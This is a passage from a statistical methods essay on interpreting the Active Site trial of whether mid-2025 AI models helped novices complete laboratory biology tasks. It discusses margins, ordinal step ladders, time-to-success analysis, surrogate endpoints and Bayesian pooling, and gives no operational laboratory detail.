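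Respondents also revised their forecasts after the actual result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of these changes may have had little to do with uplift. The virologists' median forecast was that 30% of novices would finish without AI, which was too high, so they had good reason to lower their expectations of novices in general. The superforecasters came closer, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it, but both groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

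AI developers use uplift trials to decide on safeguards, but they do not always publish margins. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that describes its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in words. The lower threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons, but the card gives no percentage or multiple for "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it had.

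The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed it in 2026 from AI that can "significantly help" to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in its risk report that its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Because the threshold has no number, a change in wording can change whether the same evidence meets it. The card does contain other numerical criteria, including model scores on biology tests, such as more than 0.80 on long virology tasks, and a twofold acceleration in the pace of Anthropic's own AI research. None measures how much the model helps a novice, so none can serve as a margin for a trial like Active Site's.

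A numerical margin would be hard to test in a small trial anyway. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial by Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people, and none by six other developers. If one person in ten succeeded in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −31 to +31 percentage points. Anthropic's graders scored written plans against a detailed rubric, which gives more information per person than pass or fail, but a trial of that size can still rule out only large effects.

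### Which margins does the Active Site trial exclude?

The table compares the primary result with several proposed or expected effects. An effect counts as excluded if it is above the upper end of the 95% interval, which is +6.9 points for the difference and 2.62 for the ratio.

| Effect | Difference | Excluded? | Ratio | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold uplift in the forecasting study (5% to 25%) | 20 points | Yes | 5 | Yes |
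| The team's planning assumption (18.8% to 40.4%) | 21.6 points | Yes | 2.15 | No |
| Median forecasts (12% to 27%) | 15 points | Yes | 2.25 | No |
| Tripling of the observed control rate (6.6% to 19.7%) | 13.2 points | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Doubling of the observed control rate (6.6% to 13.2%) | 6.6 points | No | 2 | No |

A trial co-author, writing for METR, gave 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The Active Site result rules out an uplift that large for mid-2025 models.

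How the planning assumption and the forecasts compare with the result depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio, because they started from much higher base rates. The difference is the natural choice for estimating how many more people like these participants could finish. The ratio matters more if someone expects it to hold for better-prepared people. If 20% of a better-prepared group would succeed without AI, multiplying that rate by 2.62 would give 52% with AI, while adding 6.9 percentage points would give 27%. The trial cannot show which of the two, if either, would hold for that group.

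The confidence level also affects whether the result rules out an effect near the limit. At the one-sided 5% level the team used for its test, the upper limit for the difference falls to about 5.4 points. This would exclude a 6.6-point gain, but the corresponding interval for the ratio would still include 2. Since a small change in method can change whether a doubling is ruled out, a report should treat that question as undecided. For the same reason, researchers should fix the margin, the scale and the confidence level before they see the data. Otherwise, they could choose a margin just above the interval and report that the trial ruled it out.

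### For whom?

All these limits apply to the average across the novices in the trial, who were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour. Suppose AI access raised the completion rate by 50 percentage points for one novice in ten and did nothing for the others. The average gain would be five points, which the trial does not rule out. An average is enough for most uses of AI, but people who set out to do harm are not a random sample of novices, so the average may not apply to them.

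Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more than others and found none. They could do this only for cell culture, where enough people had succeeded, and the estimates were imprecise. With each standard deviation increase in non-verbal reasoning ability, the effect of AI on the odds of success could change by a factor of anywhere from 0.39 to 2.27 (95% interval), so AI might help able people much more than others, or much less. The paper mostly avoids the error that Altman and Bland described, but makes it when discussing how much people used the models. It says that heavier users did not do better at cell culture, and that this is evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But the estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are hardly evidence against such a relationship.

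The result does not cover trained biologists or teams, and according to the co-author's account for METR, the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat. Participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, so completing all three tasks would not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because people may become better at using AI and developers may build better tools around it. A larger trial with the same kind of participants and models would narrow the interval but would not resolve these limitations.

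## How should progress through intermediate steps be analysed?

Only nine people finished the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but most of the other 144 got part of the way, and the team recorded how far. Recording partial progress gives a trial much more data, but the data are easy to misread, mainly because progress at one step depends on the steps before it.

### The ladders

The team divided the four main tasks into 22 procedural steps, with seven for molecular cloning and five each for cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification. The first step in each task is the participant's report of having started, and the last is full success. A participant's score on a task is the furthest step they reached, or zero if they never started.

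The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, where 12 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 14 of 76 without it. Active Site's summary for general readers gives the count as "16 out of 17 steps" without defining the 17. Leaving out the four self-reported starts would give 18, not 17. A report should use the count of 22, because readers can check it against the team's published list of steps.

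It is less clear when the team drew up the ladders of procedural steps. The team lists completion of the core sequence, success on each task and time to success as the outcomes it specified in advance. It does not list the procedural steps, and it calls its findings about progress exploratory. Seven of the 22 steps match a success criterion or milestone that the team had defined separately. The other 15 should count as post hoc unless the team can produce a version of the ladders from before unblinding.

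The ladder of steps for virus production leaves out the registered milestone and instead uses a lower threshold on the same measurement. Ten people in each arm reached the milestone, which is a slightly lower rate in the AI arm because that arm had one more person. Counting the milestone as a separate step would have added a second exception. There may be a good reason for the lower threshold, but a reader who sees only "21 of 22" cannot know that the count depends on this choice.

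### Why 21 of 22 is not 21 confirmations

Anyone who reaches step 5 also counts as having reached steps 1 to 4, so the 22 steps can't be treated as separate experiments. If they were separate and AI made no difference, the AI arm would lead at 21 or more of them about once in 180,000 trials, but that figure is meaningless here because the steps overlap.

In the following invented example, each arm has 20 people. The arms have identical results except that one person in the AI arm finished and her counterpart in the control arm never started.

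| Step | Stopped here, without AI | Stopped here, with AI | Got at least this far, without AI | Got at least this far, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never started) | 5 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 (success) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The AI arm leads at all five steps because of one person. If AI had no effect and the five steps were independent, the AI arm would lead at all of them by chance one time in 32. If participants must instead complete the steps in order, and the six possible stopping points are equally common, this would happen about one time in six, provided the groups are large enough for ties to be rare.

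Results on the four ladders also depend on one another. Each ladder covers the same 153 people, and a capable or persistent person tends to do well on several. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. This requirement kept 34 people in the control arm and 24 in the AI arm at the bottom of the virus-production ladder. The AI arm could therefore lead on the lower steps of virus production even if the models didn't help with that task.

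The count also depends on how many steps the team divided each task into. Splitting one early step into three would change 21 of 22 to 23 of 24 without any new observations.

Even so, a lead at nearly every step of four ladders would be unusual if AI had no effect. A permutation test could measure how unusual by shuffling the arm labels among the 153 participants thousands of times and counting how often one arm leads at 21 or more steps. Each participant's record would stay intact, so the test would account for correlations between steps and between tasks. It would not correct for choosing a ladder after seeing the results.

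### One odds ratio for a whole ladder

Instead of counting leads, the team fitted a cumulative logit model to each task. Let Y be the furthest step a participant reached, and let x be 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. For each step k, the model is:

log [ P(Y ≥ k) ÷ P(Y < k) ] = aₖ + βx

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of reaching at least step k. The number aₖ reflects how hard that step is to reach without AI, so it differs from step to step. The effect of AI, β, has no subscript k because the model assumes proportional odds, meaning that the odds ratio, eᵝ, is the same at every step.

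One can picture progress as a continuous scale that thresholds divide into levels. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a chapter of an online companion to a statistics textbook, illustrates this with a bell curve and vertical lines marking the thresholds, six of them for an outcome with seven levels. The logit version uses a similarly shaped curve. AI access shifts the whole curve right or left, while the thresholds stay fixed.

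A constant odds ratio does not mean a constant gain in percentage points. Here is what an odds ratio of 2 would do on an invented ladder of three steps:

| Step | Reached without AI | Reached with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 13 points |

The model includes each participant once per task, so it doesn't count one person's progress as several pieces of evidence. It still analyses the four tasks separately, and readers should not treat their results as four independent findings.

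The team fitted the models with Bayesian methods and reports the probability that the odds ratio is above 1, which ranges from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. These probabilities favour AI on every task, including molecular cloning, but the evidence is weaker than it may sound. A 95% credible interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end excludes an odds ratio of 1 only if the probability of benefit is above 97.5% or below 2.5%. All four probabilities fall between these limits, so all four intervals include an odds ratio of 1 (no effect). A report should give each task's odds ratio and credible interval alongside the probability of benefit.

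### Does the assumption hold?

The published counts allow a partial check. For three of the tasks, the milestone is also a step on the ladder, so the odds ratio there can be compared with the one for full success. These ratios are calculated directly from the numbers of people:

| Task | Odds ratio at the milestone | Odds ratio at full success |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 1.29 | 0.82 |
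| RNA quantification | 2.19 | 1.65 |

For cell culture, a single odds ratio is a fair summary. For molecular cloning, the two ratios are on opposite sides of 1 because more people got most of the way with AI but slightly fewer finished. A single odds ratio above 1 averages these results, so readers could infer that AI also raised the odds of finishing.

The difference between the two cloning ratios could still be due to chance. A test that allows for the overlap between the steps gives a two-sided P value of about 0.10, which overstates the evidence for a difference because cloning was singled out only after a look at the data. The data therefore do not refute the proportional-odds assumption for cloning, but with only 26 people finishing across the two arms, the test had little power to detect a violation.

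Researchers can let the effect of AI differ between steps rather than assume it is constant, although each estimate then becomes less precise. Whichever model they choose, they should report how many people in each arm reached each step. Readers can then see whether an odds ratio of 1.5 reflects more people finishing or more people getting started.

### A model of where people get stuck

The sequential model, also called the continuation-ratio model, treats a ladder as a series of hurdles. At each step it considers only the people who got that far, and models whether they went on:

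log [ P(Y > k | Y ≥ k) ÷ P(Y = k | Y ≥ k) ] = aₖ + βₖx

The vertical bar means "among those with". A forum thread, *Nominal data and Kruschke's "conditional logistic" approach*, works through a small example in brms, the software that the Active Site team used. Of 475 observations on a four-level outcome, 80 are at the first level and 395 are above it, so the odds of stopping at the first level are 80/395, or about 0.20. Of those 395, 114 are at the second level and 281 are above it, so the odds of stopping there are 114/281, or about 0.41. The odds for the third level are calculated the same way.

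A sequential model is useful because it allows each hurdle to have its own effect, βₖ. If AI helps people choose materials but doesn't help with the final stage, a sequential model can represent that, whereas a proportional-odds model estimates a single effect across all steps. The sequential model also suits tasks whose steps must be done in order.

But after the first step, the model compares groups that were not formed by randomisation. Suppose each arm of a trial has 50 stronger and 50 weaker participants, and the task has two steps. All the stronger participants pass step 1 in either arm, while 20% of the weaker ones pass it without AI and 80% with it. AI has no effect on step 2. Among participants who reach that step, 80% of the stronger ones and 20% of the weaker ones pass in either arm.

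| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger participants who passed step 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker participants who passed step 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Total who passed step 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Total who also passed step 2 | 42 | 48 |
| Pass rate at step 2, among those who reached it | 70% | 53% |

In this example, AI does not affect anyone's performance at step 2. The pass rate in the last row is lower with AI because AI helped 30 more of the weaker participants reach that step, which makes AI look harmful. Among everyone randomised, more people finished in the AI arm, 48 against 42. The bias can go the other way if the AI arm loses weaker participants at an early step.

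The cloning results have the same pattern. Of those who reached the milestone, 12 of 22 (55%) went on to succeed with AI and 14 of 18 (78%) without it. This gap could mean that the models hindered people at the end, perhaps because people trusted bad advice, but the invented example shows that a gap like this can also arise without any such harm. The example does not fully explain the real gap, because the trial's AI arm had two fewer finishers among everyone randomised, whereas the example's AI arm had more. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Even if the 22 and the 18 were comparable groups, a two-sided Fisher's exact test of the gap between them would give a P value of about 0.19.

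The same caution applies to success rates among the people admitted to virus production. If AI had helped some weaker participants through cell culture, comparing these rates between trial arms would understate its help with virus production.

Researchers can still use a sequential model safely if they convert its results into shares of everyone randomised to each arm. Multiplying the pass rates at successive hurdles gives the share who reached each step. In the invented trial, this share is 90% × 53%, or 48%, with AI and 60% × 70%, or 42%, without it, and the comparison between the two is randomised. The pass rates at single hurdles describe where people stopped, and a report should label them as descriptive.

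### How soon people succeeded

Two people may both succeed at cell culture, one in the second week and the other in the eighth. An analysis of time captures this difference, which success rates miss. People who never succeed complicate that analysis. Leaving them out and comparing the finishers' average times would repeat the mistake above, because AI may have changed who finished.

Restricted mean survival time avoids this by fixing a horizon, such as 53 days, and averaging over everyone the time they spent without having succeeded, up to that point. Someone who succeeds on day 20 contributes 20 days, and someone who is still trying at the end contributes 53. For these two people the average is 36.5 days. If S(t) is the share of an arm that has not yet succeeded at time t, and τ is the horizon, then:

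RMST = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

This is the area under the curve of people who have not yet succeeded, and a lower number means earlier or more frequent success. The team had specified time to success in advance as an exploratory outcome. Its results, in days, were:

| Outcome | Horizon | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 53 | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.3 (−10.2 to +3.7) |
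| Cell culture | 53 | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 41.8 | 42.2 | +0.4 (−1.5 to +2.3) |
| Virus production | 39 | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.2) |
| RNA quantification | 23 | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.8 (−1.9 to +0.3) |
| All three core tasks | 53 | 51.9 | 52.0 | +0.1 (−1.3 to +1.5) |

For cell culture, the AI arm succeeded six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), and the interval for the difference excludes zero. This average includes people who never succeeded, so it is not the time a typical finisher saved. If the AI arm had had 25% more successes than the control arm, but at the same pace, the difference would have been about three and a half days. So more than half of the six days probably comes from more people succeeding, and the rest from people succeeding earlier.

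The difference of six days is safer to report than the difference in medians, which is two weeks. Half the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half the control arm by day 45. But only 55% of the control arm ever succeeded, so its curve crosses the halfway mark near the end of the trial, where one or two people can move the median a long way. The 95% confidence interval for the control arm's median starts at day 35 and has no upper limit.

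The cell culture result is also one of six in the table. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests, would raise its P value from 0.02 to about 0.12. That correction is strict when outcomes are related, as these are, but the result is still far from confirmed. The result and the higher success rate in cell culture are not separate evidence, because both come largely from the same people.

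The apparent effect of AI on micropipetting can depend heavily on the choice of summary. The difference in restricted mean time is compatible with no effect (P = 0.36). A log-rank test, which compares how quickly people in each arm succeed among those who have not yet done so, gives a one-sided P value of 0.016. The median times were two days with AI and three without. The arms differed early, when most people in both passed, but the slowest participants dominate the mean and make it imprecise. The P values differ partly because the first is two-sided and the second is one-sided. A team that reported only one of these analyses could make AI appear to have either a clear effect or none.

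The interval in the last row of the table is narrow, roughly a day and a half on either side of zero, because of the same floor effect. So few people completed all three tasks that the average in both arms is close to the horizon whatever the effect of AI. The control arm's average is only about 1.1 days below the horizon, so doubling its number of finishers, at the same pace, would lower the average by about another 1.1 days, which is inside the interval. The time analysis therefore cannot exclude a doubling of the completion rate, and neither can the primary endpoint.

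The success rates count people who quit as not having succeeded, whereas the time analysis treats them as censored, meaning that they contribute information only up to the day they left. The time analysis therefore estimates what would have happened if nobody had left, and it assumes that those who quit would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stayed. That assumption is too optimistic if people quit because they were failing. A report should state that the time results and the success rates have different estimands.

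The team also reported the median number of attempts needed to succeed, which was three with AI and four without for cell culture, and five with AI and eight without for micropipetting. If these medians cover only people who succeeded, as their label suggests, the comparisons between them are not randomised.

### More power, less meaning

Ordinal outcomes have the advantage of using information from every participant. Suppose AI access doubles the odds of getting further at every step, and participants are spread evenly over six levels. By a standard approximation, a trial with 153 people would have about 79% power to detect this effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The team estimated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing all three core tasks. Reaching 90% power would take about 110 people per arm with the ordinal outcome and about 435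 with completion alone.

Participants rarely spread out so evenly. If 70% of them stayed at the bottom level and the rest were evenly spread, the power would fall to about 64%, still much higher than 36%. The gain in power also depends on AI helping at every level. If it helps only at the top, the people at the lower levels add noise, and the ordinal analysis may have less power than simply comparing how many participants finished.

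A model that uses only the order of the steps gives a result without a clear meaning. Someone assessing risk can use "seven more finishers per 100 people", but "odds of further progress 1.5 times as high" could mean that more people finished, or that more people asked for materials and then failed. The model also ignores how much each step matters, although the last matters far more to most readers than the first. Researchers could weight each step by its importance, but they would have to justify the weights and fix them in advance.

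AI can also more easily affect the lower steps without improving anyone's laboratory work. Blinded staff assessed the final results, but the first step on each ladder is a participant's own report of having started, and participants knew whether they had AI. A chatbot that encourages people to begin a second task before finishing the first would raise the AI arm's scores on the lower steps. The team interprets the results as showing that the models reduced barriers to starting tasks and helped people get further. That would be a real effect, but an ordinal model cannot show whether those people would have finished with more time.

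## When does partial progress show that people could finish?

In the Active Site trial, the AI arm led at almost every procedural step but not in finishing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that this lead would matter anyway, because people who reach later steps "may be more likely to eventually achieve completion" than people who fail early. The argument is plausible, since the trial stopped after eight weeks and some participants probably lacked time rather than ability. But it works only if three things are true:

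1. The recorded step means what its name suggests.
2. Reaching the step raises a person's chance of finishing.
3. When AI gets more people to the step, more people finish as a result.

The last two are easy to confuse. Even if a step predicts very well who will finish, AI can help more people reach that step without increasing the number who finish.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when an outcome takes years to observe. They often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the final outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surrogates that predict individual patients' outcomes from those that also predict how well a treatment will work.

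Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them pathologists find no cancer left in the tissue. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, patients with no cancer left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those with some remaining (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). In trials of drug treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. An intermediate outcome can therefore stand in for a final one, but researchers need several trials to find out whether a particular one does.

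Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate, and all three could apply to novices in a laboratory. First, patients with a better outlook tend to do well on both the surrogate and the final outcome, as abler participants would. Second, a treatment can also affect the final outcome by another route, just as a chatbot that helps with planning could still give bad advice later. Third, doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate, and a participant who sees that cell culture is going well may similarly spend the next week on cloning instead.

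Sometimes a treatment improves an intermediate measure, and improvement in that measure is associated with a better final outcome, but the treatment makes the final outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, and later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

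The statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a valid surrogate. In the terms of an uplift trial, they are:

- AI access changes how many people reach the step.
- AI access changes how many people finish.
- People who reach the step are more likely to finish.
- Among people with the same result on the step, those with and without AI are equally likely to finish, or P(finish | step, arm) = P(finish | step).

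The Active Site trial cannot meet the second criterion, because it found no clear effect on finishing. This makes the criteria awkward to use, since a team that had found such an effect would hardly need the intermediate step as evidence. Meeting all four criteria would not prove causation, because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, they ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. People who reach the same step may differ in other ways that affect whether they finish, since the experiment did not assign them to reach it.

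*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) is a reporting standard for trials with a surrogate as a primary outcome. Researchers following it should be explicit about what they did. It does not strictly apply to the Active Site trial, whose primary endpoint was completion of the core tasks. But by analogy, a team that uses steps as evidence about finishing should say which final outcome each step stands in for, and what evidence connects the two. Active Site partly does this by calling the individual tasks "less direct proxies for end-to-end success".

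### Did people choose the right materials?

One step in the cloning task was requesting the correct materials. The trial team coded 56 people in the AI arm as having completed this step, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. It looked as though most people knew which materials to use but lacked the practical skill to use them.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND compared the requests with participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested several options at once, and the original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

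| Molecular cloning, AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Randomised | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the correct materials, in the original coding | 56 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the correct method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original coding correctly recorded what people requested, but a request that includes the right answer among several wrong ones is weak evidence that the person knows which one is right.

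This matters because readers disagreed about why success rates in the trial were low. Some took the low rates as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only from practice. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. Of the 65 people in the AI arm who did not succeed at cloning, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, and 17 made the right choices but still did not succeed. Wrong choices were therefore a larger obstacle than the original coding suggested, though lack of practical skill or time still stopped many people.

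Recoding people by their last attempt may overstate how many failed because of their choices. Suppose someone chooses the right materials, makes a mistake at the bench and then switches to the wrong ones. The recoding counts her as having chosen wrongly, although her first failure was a practical one. This can happen only to people who failed, because those who succeeded had little reason to try again.

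SecureBio had also taken a public position on the question nine days earlier, when it published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a post by Jia, Bostock, Mak and others. The post argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis. This is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the coding, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

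### Why 12 of 29 is not an effect of AI

Of the 29 people who made the right choices, 12 succeeded, or 41% (95% Wilson confidence interval 26% to 59%). Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the practical stage "could be as high as" this, but acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway.

The 41% describes only people who had AI, so it cannot measure what AI added. That would require a comparison with the control arm, where 14 people succeeded at cloning. At least those 14 must have requested the correct materials. At most 55 of the 76 people in the control arm could have, because the AI arm had a higher rate on this step (56 of 77). The control arm's equivalent of the 41% could therefore be anything from 25% (14 of 55) to 100% (14 of 14). Even if someone recoded the control arm, comparing the two percentages would not give a randomised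 estimate.

The recoding also leaves open whether the AI arm was really ahead at choosing materials. Recoding both arms could reverse the lead if people in the control arm chose more carefully, or increase it if they requested even more options at random. A fair recoding would cover all 153 participants by the same rules. The coders should not know who had AI, so someone would first have to remove mentions of chatbots from the notebooks.

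The counts also cannot show how many of the wrong choices resulted from the models' advice. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, but not what participants would have chosen without it. People in the control arm may have made the wrong choices just as often.

### Better advice from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They suggest that future trials could therefore find greater uplift.

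The reanalysis assessed the quality of the 2026 models' advice. No novices used those models in a laboratory, so correct advice is itself a surrogate for what people would achieve with it. As a rough calculation, suppose better advice had led all 31 people who chose wrongly to choose correctly, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the others. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of 76 (18%) in the control arm. If the 31 were less able and succeeded at half that rate, the AI arm's total would be about 18 (24%).

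Both figures assume that participants would have followed the advice, and both are based on an uncertain 41%. They are reason enough to run a new trial with newer models, but they are not an estimate of its result.

### Effort and skill

A participant can reach some steps by trying and others only by getting something right. The 22 procedural steps divide as follows:

| What a participant had to do | Steps | AI arm ahead at |
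|---|---|---|
| Start, request materials, or produce or submit something that need not be correct | 10 | 10 |
| Request the correct materials | 3 | 3 |
| Produce a result that met a standard | 9 | 8 |

So 10 of the 22 steps mainly record effort. The cloning reanalysis suggests that the three steps for requesting correct materials partly record effort too, since a participant may be able to pass them by requesting many materials. The remaining nine steps are better evidence of skill, and the AI arm led on eight of them, though these steps still overlap.

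In the cloning task, the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A participant with such an answer can request materials on the first day and be no closer to finishing. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to believe that it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

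Help with getting started could still matter a good deal to a company whose staff avoid unfamiliar work. A finding that AI helps people start is weaker evidence about misuse, because someone determined to do harm probably needs less encouragement than a student paid by the hour. A report should therefore give the results for effort and skill separately.

### The virus-production milestone

In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production but only 10 reached its registered milestone, so people could succeed without reaching it. The milestone might still predict success, but we can't tell from the published totals. If all 10 people who reached it also succeeded, their success rate was 100%, compared with 6% (4 of 67) for everyone else in the arm. If none of them succeeded, the rates were 0% and 21% (14 of 67). These extremes are unlikely, but both fit the totals. The team could resolve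 this by publishing a table for each arm showing how many people achieved both results, only one, or neither.

The mismatch is not visible in the ladder for virus production because the ladder's threshold is one fifth as high as the registered milestone's. The team may have chosen the lower threshold because participants received small amounts of material, which was also the reason for the lower success threshold. A lower threshold may capture early progress better, but researchers who use one should also report the milestone result and when they chose the threshold.

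The ladder also counts everyone who succeeded as having reached the step below, even if they did not meet its threshold. If anyone succeeded that way, part of the AI arm's lead at the lower step could come from its five-person lead in success, although that step is supposed to be evidence about the chance of success.

### Does a lead at the milestone carry through?

In the other three tasks, nobody could succeed without reaching the milestone, so reaching it predicts success by definition. This is less informative than it sounds, because nobody could succeed without entering the laboratory either. It is harder to tell whether the extra people who reach a milestone with AI can also finish.

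When a milestone is necessary, the risk ratio for success is the ratio for reaching the milestone multiplied by the ratio for succeeding after it:

| Task | Ratio for reaching the milestone | × Ratio for succeeding after it | = Ratio for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| RNA quantification | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1.58 |

In cell culture, the AI arm led at the milestone and kept that lead in final success. In RNA quantification, it kept only part of its lead, although only 13 people succeeded across the two arms. In cloning, more people reached the milestone with AI but fewer succeeded, even though reaching the milestone was necessary for success. This result has the form of the surrogate paradox.

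The table cannot show that AI harmed people at the end of cloning, because the comparison in the middle column is not randomised and the ratios in the other two columns are all compatible with no effect. Even so, it shows that a report should not forecast that 21% more people would eventually succeed just because the rate of reaching the milestone was 21% higher.

### What longer follow-up would settle

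When the trial ended, 10 people in the AI arm and four in the control arm had reached the cloning milestone but had not succeeded. If all 14 had finished with a few more weeks, the number of successes would have matched the milestone totals of 22 and 18, which are still compatible with no effect. Other people could also have reached the milestone with more time, and the existing data cannot show how many from each arm would have done so.

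A new, longer trial could compare how many people finish among everyone randomised. This would help show why AI might produce an early lead. If AI only makes people faster, the control arm should catch up once both arms have enough time, but the gap in completion should remain if AI lets people do work they could not otherwise do. These explanations are hard to distinguish in an eight-week trial when most people have not finished by the end.

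The team would need to maintain the difference in AI access between the arms throughout the trial, which is harder in longer trials. It should also define the steps in advance and record when each person reaches each one. If many people drop out, the team should try to learn whether they had stopped making progress or had other things to do.

To establish that a step is a reliable surrogate for finishing, researchers would need to compare AI's effect on the step with its effect on finishing across several trials; one longer trial would not be enough. The relationship might also change as models improve. Buyse and colleagues describe such a change in advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers used the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. In 10 trials from a period when patients had few options after progression, treatment effects on the surrogate explained 98%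 of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%.

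## What does a Bayesian posterior add, and what does it depend on?

When few participants finish, researchers can also learn more from a trial by analysing its tasks together. Hong and colleagues did this in a post-hoc analysis because success rates were too low for the planned tests to detect much. Their Bayesian model estimated that AI access multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability of benefit. For a hypothetical typical task outside the trial, the estimated ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of benefit. The paper's abstract gives only the figures for the typical task.

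The observed ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, meaning the AI arm did worse. The model used data from the same 153 people, so the difference between 0.79 and its estimate of 1.32 has to come from their results on individual tasks and from assumptions about how the tasks are related.

### How the model works

The data are 765 outcomes, a success or failure for each of 153 people on each of five tasks. For person i and task j, a model of the kind the team describes is:

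log [ P(success) ÷ P(failure) ] = aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼxᵢ

As in the team's model of procedural steps, the left side is the log odds and x is 1 for people with AI. The term aⱼ is high for an easy task, such as micropipetting, and low for a hard one, such as molecular cloning. The term sᵢ is the person's general skill, which the model estimates from their results on all five tasks. The model includes it because five successes by one capable person are weaker evidence about AI than five successes by different people. The term bⱼ is the effect of AI on task j. The model works in odds, and the team converted the results to risk ratios afterwards.

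The team chose partial pooling, a compromise between assuming that AI has the same effect on every task (complete pooling) and estimating each task's effect separately (no pooling). Partial pooling treats the five effects, bⱼ, as draws from one bell curve with centre β and spread τ, and estimates the curve together with the effects. This moves imprecise estimates further towards the centre than precise ones.

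A Bayesian model also needs priors for all these quantities. The team used weakly informative priors, which assign low probability to absurd values, such as an odds ratio of 1,000, but are meant to have little other effect on the estimates. The software then drew thousands of sets of values from the posterior. For each set, the team could simulate successes with and without AI and calculate a risk ratio.

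### What does the 1.32 describe?

The 1.32 that Hong and colleagues give "for completion of the core task sequence" probably refers to finishing all three core tasks, though the published description does not establish this. The wording suggests it, and Active Site quotes the same interval, rounded, directly after the rates of finishing all three. But the paper's methods section describes only simulated outcomes for each participant and task, from which the team calculated risk ratios, so the 1.32 could also be an average over the three tasks.

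The interpretation of the 1.32 depends on what counted as success. Across the three core tasks, the AI arm had 79 successes, or 1.03 per person, and the control arm had 65, or 0.86 per person. The ratio is 1.20, compared with 0.79 for finishing all three tasks. The model therefore slightly increased an observed gain if the 1.32 is an average, but turned an observed shortfall into an estimated gain if it is joint completion. One sentence in the paper defining success would have resolved the ambiguity.

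### Pooling the core tasks by hand

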